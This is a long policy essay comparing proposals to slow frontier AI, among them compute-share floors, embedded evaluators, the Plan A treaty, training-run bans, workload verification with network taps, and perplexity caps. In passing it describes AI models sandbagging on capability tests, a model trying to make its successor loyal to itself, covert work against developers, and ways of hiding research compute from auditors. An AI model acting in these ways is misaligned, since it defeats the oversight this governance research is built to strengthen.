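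METR's access also showed that a literally accurate public statement by Anthropic had left out something important. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A compute declaration could mislead in the same way if it gave an annual average for a share that had doubled in December.

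But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes of a speed-up, but a weaker one for withholding a total such as the share of compute that agents use.

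Anthropic has since given METR more lasting access. Amodei had promised in September to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. It named compute among the commercially sensitive information that the company could not publish but that evaluators might need. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can ask them to remove some information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may tell readers about these requests and whether it agreed.

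OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four is assigned to check how OpenAI divides its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to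 talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public learned from insiders that OpenAI had fallen short of its 20 percent pledge, so if staff became afraid to speak, that would weaken one of the few checks known to have worked on a compute promise.

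These episodes support the reply to the objection, but the support is stronger if disclosure is a legal duty than if it is voluntary, as IFP prefers. IFP thinks governments may already be able to enforce domestic rules by threatening legal action, but this requires a rule that developers could break. If the law required the compute breakdown, a developer that falsified it could face penalties, and an employee who exposed the falsehood would be reporting a violation of law, which California's whistleblower protections can cover. If disclosure were voluntary, the employee would have to rely on a reasonable belief that the company was creating a catastrophic danger, which is harder to show from a misstated percentage. Congress could require developers to file that one figure confidentially and show it to an evaluator with METR's level of access, without capping anything.

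## The case for binding shares of compute

Supporters of binding shares want the law to limit how much of a developer's compute can go into making more capable models. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and writes policy scenarios, published the most detailed proposal in August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The proposal is mainly meant to lower the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, by slowing capability research and moving some of the chips to safety research. The group worked out the ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

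### The two floors

Under AI Futures Project's proposal, the US government would require each frontier developer to spend minimum shares of its compute on external inference and on safety research that the developer publishes. These could be, for example, 70 percent and 25 percent, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and research agents. Compute donated to outside safety nonprofits would count toward the safety minimum. AI Futures Project thinks either minimum could slow progress by itself if it were high enough, but it combines them so that companies keep earning revenue while safety research grows.

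The invented developer in the first section did 64.8 million chip-hours of declared work in a month. The floors would change its books as follows:

| Use | Before (million chip-hours) | With both floors (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | 18.00 | 45.36 |
| Published safety research | Not listed separately | 16.20 |
| Training, experiments and research agents | 46.80 | 3.24 |
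| Total declared use | 64.80 | 64.80 |

Training, experiments and agents would have to fit into about a fourteenth of the hours they had before. However, the old total of 46.8 million hours presumably included some safety research that could move to the row above.

The table applies the percentages to hours in use. If they applied to all available hours, this developer could not comply, because it loses 8 percent of its hours to idle and broken chips and the floors leave only 5 percent. A statute would have to specify which total the percentages apply to. It would also need a tight tolerance, since the 1.44 million hours that the developer cannot explain equal 44 percent of its new allowance for capability research.

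The amount of compute in a fixed share also grows with the fleet. If a developer quadrupled its computing every year, as Anthropic has recently done with its compute spending, then in two years 5 percent of its fleet would equal 80 percent of today's fleet. The floors would still keep capability research far below what the developer would otherwise have done, but would not stop it from growing.

The floors have an advantage over a cap on research agents alone because they limit the combined compute for agents, experiments and training. Their effect therefore depends less on whether extra agents can make up for a shortage of experiments. Inspectors also would not have to separate an agent's inference from the experiments it starts. But a developer could spend all the remaining compute on agents, so the floors would not stop it from automating its research.

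The change would be drastic for real companies, since serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. Anthropic has enough unmet demand to sell more inference, but prices would probably fall if every developer had to do so at once.

At 100 percent, the external floor becomes a pause. Every chip has to serve customers or sit idle, so the developer cannot train new models or run experiments. AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap because the government could impose it with little preparation. The lower floors or another kind of limit would then replace it. The pause would be incomplete, because companies could generate training data and store it for later, and human engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Adding a safety floor to the pause would be desirable but difficult, because companies could label capability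 research as safety research.

### Why developers would have to publish

A safety floor is hard to enforce if auditors have to decide which experiments are about safety. The company knows much more about its work than they do, and a lot of research can make models both safer and more useful, such as techniques that make them follow instructions more reliably.

AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the company published the work, regardless of why it did the work. The group credits the safety researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea. A company that used its safety allocation to discover a faster training method would pay for all the computing and then have to share the method with its competitors. It would be better off doing such work within its 5 percent, where it could keep the results secret. Publication would also help outsiders notice flagrant cheating.

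Good safety research often needs the company's real production code. If researchers have to publish everything they use, the company may keep that code from them, and they will study models that differ from the ones it uses. AI Futures Project proposes a compromise. Companies would publish all results and, by default, all code, but the rules would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any advance in capabilities.

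Because nobody has tried this, the safety floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety results without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. Anthropic's own estimate of its safety research works out to roughly 4 percent of its total compute, so the starting level would be a small change for the company. At 25 percent, it would have to increase its safety share about sixfold and publish the work.

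Publication may be a weaker deterrent than this reasoning implies. A company that finds a better method can use it before competitors have read the paper and adapted their own systems, as one commenter pointed out under AI Futures Project's announcement of a related international plan. Publishing can also encourage capability research, because many scientists want credit for their discoveries. Another commenter reported that one of the plan's authors found this argument persuasive on a podcast and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness. A third noted that much of AI's progress so far has come from open publication, such as the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

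These objections are weaker against the domestic safety floor, since companies could still keep their other research secret. But the objections still suggest that auditors could not rely on the publication rule alone. As a fallback, AI Futures Project proposes that auditors verify that the work concerns safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor based on those gains. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would require the judgements that the publication rule avoids.

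### Who would check the shares

The auditors could be government employees or independent organisations. They would work inside the company with access similar to privileged staff's, and would check that compute recorded as external inference served outside customers. The rules would also have to stop companies from recovering training data through their customers. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice to verify the shares if penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer to have auditors as well.

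METR's access at Anthropic is the closest existing arrangement, but METR has no legal limit to enforce there. AI Futures Project wants the government to choose auditors and settle their access before the government needs them. The group also suggests using AI systems as assistant auditors, because an inspector can delete an AI's memory after the AI reads confidential material.

The government would also need to measure capabilities, so it could tighten the floors if progress was still too fast. AI Futures Project suggests a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks, with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A developer might train its models to underperform on these tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having AI systems search the company's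 research records for signs that it trained models to underperform.

### The modelled effect

AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to project how the floors would affect AI progress. It assumed that the floors take effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The baseline used the median assumptions of its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group assumed that developers spend the 5 percent remainder on capability research, and that discoveries from the 25 percent safety allocation help capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research would. It therefore modeled the two floors as an external floor of 90 percent with no safety floor.

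In the projection, the floors add much more time between Automated Coder and AI far beyond human ability. For scale, the group gives 1.5 years as an example of how long unrestricted companies might take to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. If the government imposed the floors earlier, they would mainly delay Automated Coder and add less time afterwards.

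The result depends heavily on the allowance for spillovers. To count 25 percent of safety compute as 5 percent of capability compute is to assume that an hour of published safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as an hour of capability research. No one has measured that ratio under a publication rule. If it were a half, the effective capability share would be 17.5 percent instead of 10, and the floors would gain less time.

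The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile from Automated Coder onward. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. Some members think imposing such limits today would clearly help, while others see little or no benefit. All favour moderate trials now, preferably of a safety floor between 5 and 20 percent, because by the time governments agreed that companies had reached Automated Coder, the companies might already have gone further.

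### Time at the wrong end

The main weakness of a constant share, as AI Futures Project itself points out, is that it provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research and government. A constant share may provide less time later partly because the same 5 percent restrains a company less as its models become more efficient. The government could raise the floors as capabilities grow, but with the floors already at 95 percent of compute, it could only shrink the remaining 5 percent toward zero.

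A fixed share is also a crude way to respond to danger. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself. The company should withdraw that model until it has a remedy, but the floors would let it keep using the model with its remaining 5 percent. The floors also give companies no reason to choose a safer design that costs more to run. For these reasons, AI Futures Project would ideally limit each company's assessed risk directly. It also sees allowing only older models to do AI research as a serious alternative to the floors.

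It keeps the floors on its list because governments would find them harder to abuse. The same percentages would apply to every frontier company, whereas a hostile official could bias a risk assessment against one of them. A company could still bribe inspectors to ignore a violation, but investigators could prove it more easily because they would have to show where the chip-hours went, not whether an assessor had judged fairly. Extra time at low capability levels also has some value while companies are poorly protected against theft, since competitors would have less to steal.

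### Whether China would win

The most common objection to domestic limits is that China would overtake the United States. AI Futures Project replies that the US has room to slow down temporarily. It estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. It expects the slower pace because it believes much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US could speed up again if China came close.

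The group also questions how much of a lead racing would preserve. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after one of them built it. If the companies slowed down and improved their security before building one, the US might have a larger lead when it mattered. China might also adopt similar limits because it fears the same dangers. If the two countries later negotiated a treaty, American experience with auditors would help.

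This is a good argument only for a short slowdown. The one-year figure is the group's own estimate, and the group accepts that domestic limits could gain at most about a year unless China regulates too. The government would also have to notice that China was catching up and lift the floors in time. Once they were lifted, the hypothetical developer could quickly raise its capability compute about fourteenfold by returning to its old allocation, which might cause a sudden burst of progress.

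### The international version

A month before its domestic proposal, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast. In the story, a US–China agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he describes the aim as replacing a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

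Under the agreement, the two governments would first locate advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how. Only a few companies design or manufacture these chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. For existing chips, they would use the manufacturers' customer records, and the group estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent. The owners would then move the chips to declared, licensed data centers that both countries could inspect.

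If the countries had prepared, they could refit these data centers to run models but not train them. Inference needs much less traffic between chips than training does, so engineers could remove the fast network between racks and limit the remaining connections. A rack that could send only 10 megabytes a second would need more than a day to share one full training update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights. AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while. A refit alone would not limit research agents, since they run on inference too.

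Later in the story, the two governments allow training again under a ceiling on capabilities, which they raise at the same pace in both countries. Each would know what the other's developers were doing because nearly all AI research would be public. Anyone could see the same code and designs as a company's researchers and could repeat their experiments, while model weights and customer data would stay protected. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by a METR staff member, argues that this would make regulation much easier, because outsiders could check whether a company followed a rule and its competitors' researchers would be well placed to spot violations. In METR's review of AI companies, by contrast, staff had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group could discuss the answers.

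The same author acknowledges that total openness would destroy very valuable trade secrets and erase much of the US lead over China, and expects governments to settle for independent audits. AI Futures Project also considers total openness less desirable if the US acts alone, so its domestic proposal requires only safety research to be published.

A further danger of a long agreement is that developers would accumulate chips they could not use for capability research, and could switch them all to it at once if the agreement collapsed. AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder". Its Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's data centers, so a country that left the agreement to race ahead would expect to lose its own. The plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The group considers such a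 threat less important for domestic limits, which would not last as long.

### Trust and the reasons to comply

Plan A's verification is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the countries would still have to trust each country's initial declaration of its compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He notes that the plan requires governments to declare and refit about 99 percent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although much of the technology does not exist yet, according to the project's own assessment.

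*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers a partial answer. It describes a system in which a data center's operator keeps its records and sends the inspecting country only cryptographic fingerprints of them. The inspecting country can later pick some records at random and have a secure facility check them against the fingerprints, so the operator cannot alter them or choose which ones to reveal. Apart from simple analog parts that people can examine, neither side has to trust the other's equipment. But this only works at data centers that inspectors know about. For chips missing from the first declaration, the plan relies on sales records, and about 1.5 percent could still stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a secret project with that much compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

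Friedman's doubts about the schedule are also well founded. The system needs devices that copy the traffic between chips for later checking. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions about how to build these devices for such fast connections and manufacture enough of them. He calls for a first demonstration of an inference-only refit.

Friedman's other objection is that a country may stop wanting the agreement, and better equipment would not solve that problem. Monitoring can show that a country broke a rule, but it cannot give that country a reason to keep following the rules after its leadership changes or the balance of power shifts. Plan A helps China catch up, so Washington might find it unacceptable, but Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman also thinks the threat of destruction could backfire,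 because a government that feared losing its data centers might strike first or seize the other side's.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan does not say how the two countries would settle disagreements. In one episode, China's regulators consider a new training method safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way. The essay questions whether governments would expose their economies to destruction on those terms. Nuclear deterrence depends on clear warning, such as radar detecting missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage.

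One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. He conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but argued that the US would then have more. This explains why one side might want an agreement at a given moment, but not why both would still want it years later, after the balance had changed.

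Plan A gives its agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years, and individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all, according to Friedman. He would start with narrower commitments that either side could reverse, such as notifying each other about large projects and allowing limited inspections of declared civilian data centers. The domestic floors are closer to that approach, because the US does not need China's agreement to try a 5 percent safety floor and find out whether auditors can enforce it.

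## The case for limiting chips, workloads or capability instead

A compute budget limits how many chips a developer gives its research agents, but the danger comes from what the agents produce. Agents that need less compute can do more research within the same budget, so some researchers would set limits tied more directly to that danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, would ban large training runs and certain research. Naci Cankaya, who designs ways to verify AI treaties, wants inspectors to check individual computing jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would cap how capable models may become. AI Futures Project offers two alternatives to its own compute floors, one based on the age of the models that do research and the other on the risk a company creates.

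### Banning large training runs

The treaty that Scher outlined in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* exists as a full draft, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The rules for a training run depend on how much arithmetic it takes in total:

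| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the coalition approves and monitors the run |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of California's. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think too high a limit would be disastrous.

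The coalition would also have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. At half its rated 8-bit speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so its owner could do little harm unobserved. Also at half speed, the invented developer's 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ in less than three hours if they were H100s. The coalition would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The United States has already tried to use export restrictions, with numerical caps for individual countries.

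Limits on training would not be enough, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what developers can get from 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore separately bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, no matter how little compute the research uses. The coalition would enforce this ban through national laws and look for violations through methods such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

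Together, these rules remove the need to divide permitted compute by purpose. In the accounting identity, the limit on each run restrains T, and the research ban removes the dangerous parts of E and R. Inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would not have to calculate what share of inference served customers, because the agreement sets no such share. A developer could run existing models as much as it liked for any permitted use.

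A fixed training limit also doesn't rise when developers buy more chips. The floors proposed by AI Futures Project would leave the invented developer 3.24 million chip-hours a month for capability research. If the developer used them all on one training run at half the chips' rated speed, the run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 12 times the level at which MIRI's ban begins. The developer could do that every month, and train larger models as its fleet grew.

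Supporters of budgets can reply that governments could adopt one much sooner. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and include a plan to build up to it in stages. They estimate that a US pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, half as long as AI Futures Project expects. Even if the two countries made a pact, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Nearly every country would therefore have to join or face pressure from the coalition, whereas the US could impose compute floors by itself.

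A budget could also help cover a weakness in the research ban. A company could set thousands of agents to look for better algorithms using only existing models, and this would look like ordinary inference to an inspector who checked only for training. Interviews and whistleblowers would help less once agents had replaced most of the people who might talk. If the company had to declare its research inference, inspectors could at least use a large figure to decide where to look.

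MIRI's agreement would still need some compute accounting. Inspectors would have to know the total number of chips and add up the training behind each model; otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run among several sites. But monthly totals would be too coarse to enforce the limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 280,000 of the invented developer's chip-hours, or 0.4 percent of a month's capacity, so five such runs would fit within the 2 percent of capacity that the developer leaves unexplained. Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were doing during those hours.

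### Checking individual workloads

Cankaya argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that compute totals reveal too little even when they are correct. He gives the example of a hypothetical agreement requiring countries to register their AI systems, use only approved ones, and avoid using them for forbidden purposes such as covert influence campaigns. Neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would show whether a country had complied. Two data centers could each use 80 percent of their compute for inference, one to answer customers' questions and the other to write propaganda.

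Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A research budget raises the same difficulty, since a developer can use one model both for customers and for research. Cankaya argues that if inspectors could tell those uses apart, they could also detect unapproved models and secret training. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, a single calculation from a model's input to its output.

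The cryptographic fingerprints that Plan A would use for checks between the US and China are part of his design. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Network taps record the traffic to and from the AI servers, including what goes into the models and what comes out.
2. The taps compute a hash of each piece of traffic, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The inspecting country receives only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
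3. The operator supplies a list of what the traffic contained, such as a reply to a particular customer's request.
4. The inspecting country later chooses some hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching data into computers that have no connection to the outside world.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, and can run the recorded input through the declared model again to see whether it gives the recorded output. They report only what the two countries have agreed to disclose.

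Several computers from different suppliers would repeat each calculation in the last step, so that nobody could falsify the result by tampering with just one. If zero-knowledge proofs mature, Cankaya would consider using them instead of these computers. Such proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

This would detect mislabelling, which checking that the totals add up cannot do. In the earlier example, the hypothetical developer disguised 3.6 million hours of research as external inference, and its totals still balanced. Those false entries made up a fifth of the 18 million hours it declared for customers. If inspectors examined the work done in 50 of the declared hours, chosen at random, they would expect to find agents doing research in about ten.

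Cankaya assumes that a country would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden. Following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, he reasons that inspections deter cheating when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If cheating has a 10 percent chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to exceed ten times the gain to deter it. Inspectors can raise the chance of detection by adding independent checks, since a cheat has to evade all of them every time. They can also limit their checks to a small part of the traffic, although Cankaya expects even that to mean millions of workloads a day.

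His target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also wants to install it within weeks or months, using components that manufacturers already make. The operator would have to store an enormous amount of traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch the site for anyone replacing a device or smuggling data out by radio or sound.

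Several problems remain unsolved. A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated, or because of a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cheats could blame malfunctions if inspectors excused every mismatch, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as a violation. The countries would need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, and Cankaya asks for help in designing one. He also asks how much hidden computing would matter and how to secure the equipment against sophisticated attacks.

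He wants the taps to contain as little logic as possible so that attackers have little to exploit, but taps that simple could not detect where one file ended and the next began. Inspectors would need the operator's list to find complete files, or would have to request long stretches of traffic.

The design has not yet been built. Cankaya calls version 0.2 a working draft and wants critics to look for flaws in it before anyone attacks a working system in a laboratory. AI Futures Project also lists network taps among the tools that governments or companies still need to develop.

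Supporters of budgets do not think domestic rules need to wait. AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors and government penalties to be enough, because an American company is much less able than a foreign government to tamper with chips or their supply chain. Inspectors might also prove from records that 15 percent of a fleet's hours went to research agents, but they would still need a law specifying whether that was too much. The taps could therefore help to enforce a budget.

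Workload checks in turn depend on compute accounting, since inspectors cannot tap a server they do not know about. Cankaya includes "resource accounting" among his defences against hidden work. If the recorded jobs accounted for only 90 percent of what the chips could have done, inspectors would have to find out whether the rest was idle time or work that had bypassed the taps.

### Capping capability through perplexity

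On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring AI progress by how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

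and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

OpenAI measured its models on company code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It tested base models, which have learned to predict text in pre-training but have not yet been trained to be assistants or agents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each score. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

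| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | The range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He fears that AI could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. Altman endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Business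 Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Unlike a compute budget, a perplexity limit would not loosen as training became more efficient. If a developer learned to train equally good models with half the compute, a cap in chip-hours would let it train better ones, while a perplexity limit would stop it at the same perplexity. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, favoured perplexity over compute alone for this reason in comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki also argues that the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", as quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A regulator would not have to decide whether a person or an agent had made a discovery.

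But perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes current models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including reasoning models and coding agents.

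Companies also cannot easily compare their scores, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because the two companies use the same tokens and OpenAI shared its test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would not depend on the choice of tokens. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. It would therefore be hard to choose a safe distance between limits.

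A supporter of budgets could add that the limit applies to finished models, not to the research behind them. A developer at the limit could keep its agents looking for better training methods, store the discoveries, and use them all once the limit was raised. With a cap on research compute, the developer would accumulate those discoveries more slowly.

Enforcing the limit would also require training records. A developer near the limit would want its model to score below its real capability, so auditors would have to test the model themselves and check that the developer had no better one. The accounts could help with that check, because a large amount of unexplained training compute might mean the developer had an undeclared model. They would also help explain a sudden improvement. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research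 and compute, and only partly to automation.

### Restricting research to older models

AI Futures Project recommends that the government either impose the compute floors or limit which models may do research, but not both. Under its preferred limit, companies could not use a model to conduct or assist AI research until nine months after it finished training.

The restriction would tighten automatically as progress sped up. A company that completed a new model every three months would have to do its research with a model three generations old. If it began completing one every month, the gap would grow to nine generations. AI Futures Project expects that, compared with its floors, the rule would allow faster progress while models were weak and slower progress once they were stronger, which would address its main criticism of a constant compute share. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate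 its own development might also accept the rule, since it would slow research only slightly if they were right.

The delay has other benefits. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, which would give society time to notice what the models could do. Models capable of sabotaging research or making their successors loyal to themselves would also take longer to get the opportunity.

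The rule limits the quality of the agents but not their number, so a company could run as many copies of its nine-month-old model as its chips allowed. If many weaker agents could do the work of a few stronger ones, a cap on total research inference would restrain the company more than this rule would.

Auditors would still have to recognise AI research. For new models, however, the permitted amount would be zero, so one confirmed case would prove a violation and nobody would have to add up chip-hours. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would make this harder, and AI Futures Project would drop them if they proved too complicated or easy to exploit. It also suggests allowing safety research only within a published minimum allocation, which would bring back one of the compute floors. The developer would at least need a log of which model did each internal job.

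### Limiting risk directly

AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best option in principle. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month. Companies could then move quickly when they had good evidence of safety. They would also have a reason to agree on safer AI methods, even ones ten times less efficient.

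The 1 percent figure comes from the group's example of a 1.5-year transition from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. The group supposes that a full-speed transition would carry a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 42 percent. But regulation is meant to lengthen the transition. Over 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so the government would also need to limit the total risk.

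Even 1 percent a month is far more than other industries accept. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks companies might struggle to stay under 1 percent while AI is changing rapidly. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces an unexpectedly capable model, and internal rules to ensure staff follow them.

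Supporters of budgets, including AI Futures Project, reply that nobody can measure such a risk the way an auditor can count chip-hours. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and the METR risk report that the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates. A monthly ceiling might also encourage companies to reduce immediate dangers while neglecting research that would take years to produce results.

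The assessors would need compute accounts to identify where a company was using AI to automate its research. AI Futures Project wants companies to start sharing their compute allocations for this kind of assessment. Without knowing what share of the chips the agents used, an assessor would have little basis for estimating how soon a more dangerous model might arrive.

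## Country caps under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set numerical caps on the advanced AI chips companies could send to most countries. The caps governed where chips were located, not how much research they were used for. But the department had to settle questions that a research budget also raises, such as what to count, over what period, as a share of what total, and who keeps the records. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply.

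### The three groups of countries

The full text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, usually called BIS, is the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then granted exemptions that depended on the destination and the buyer:

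- **Allied group:** the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Companies based there could generally obtain chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Restricted group:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence, as it had before.
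- **Middle group:** every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia. The country caps applied here.

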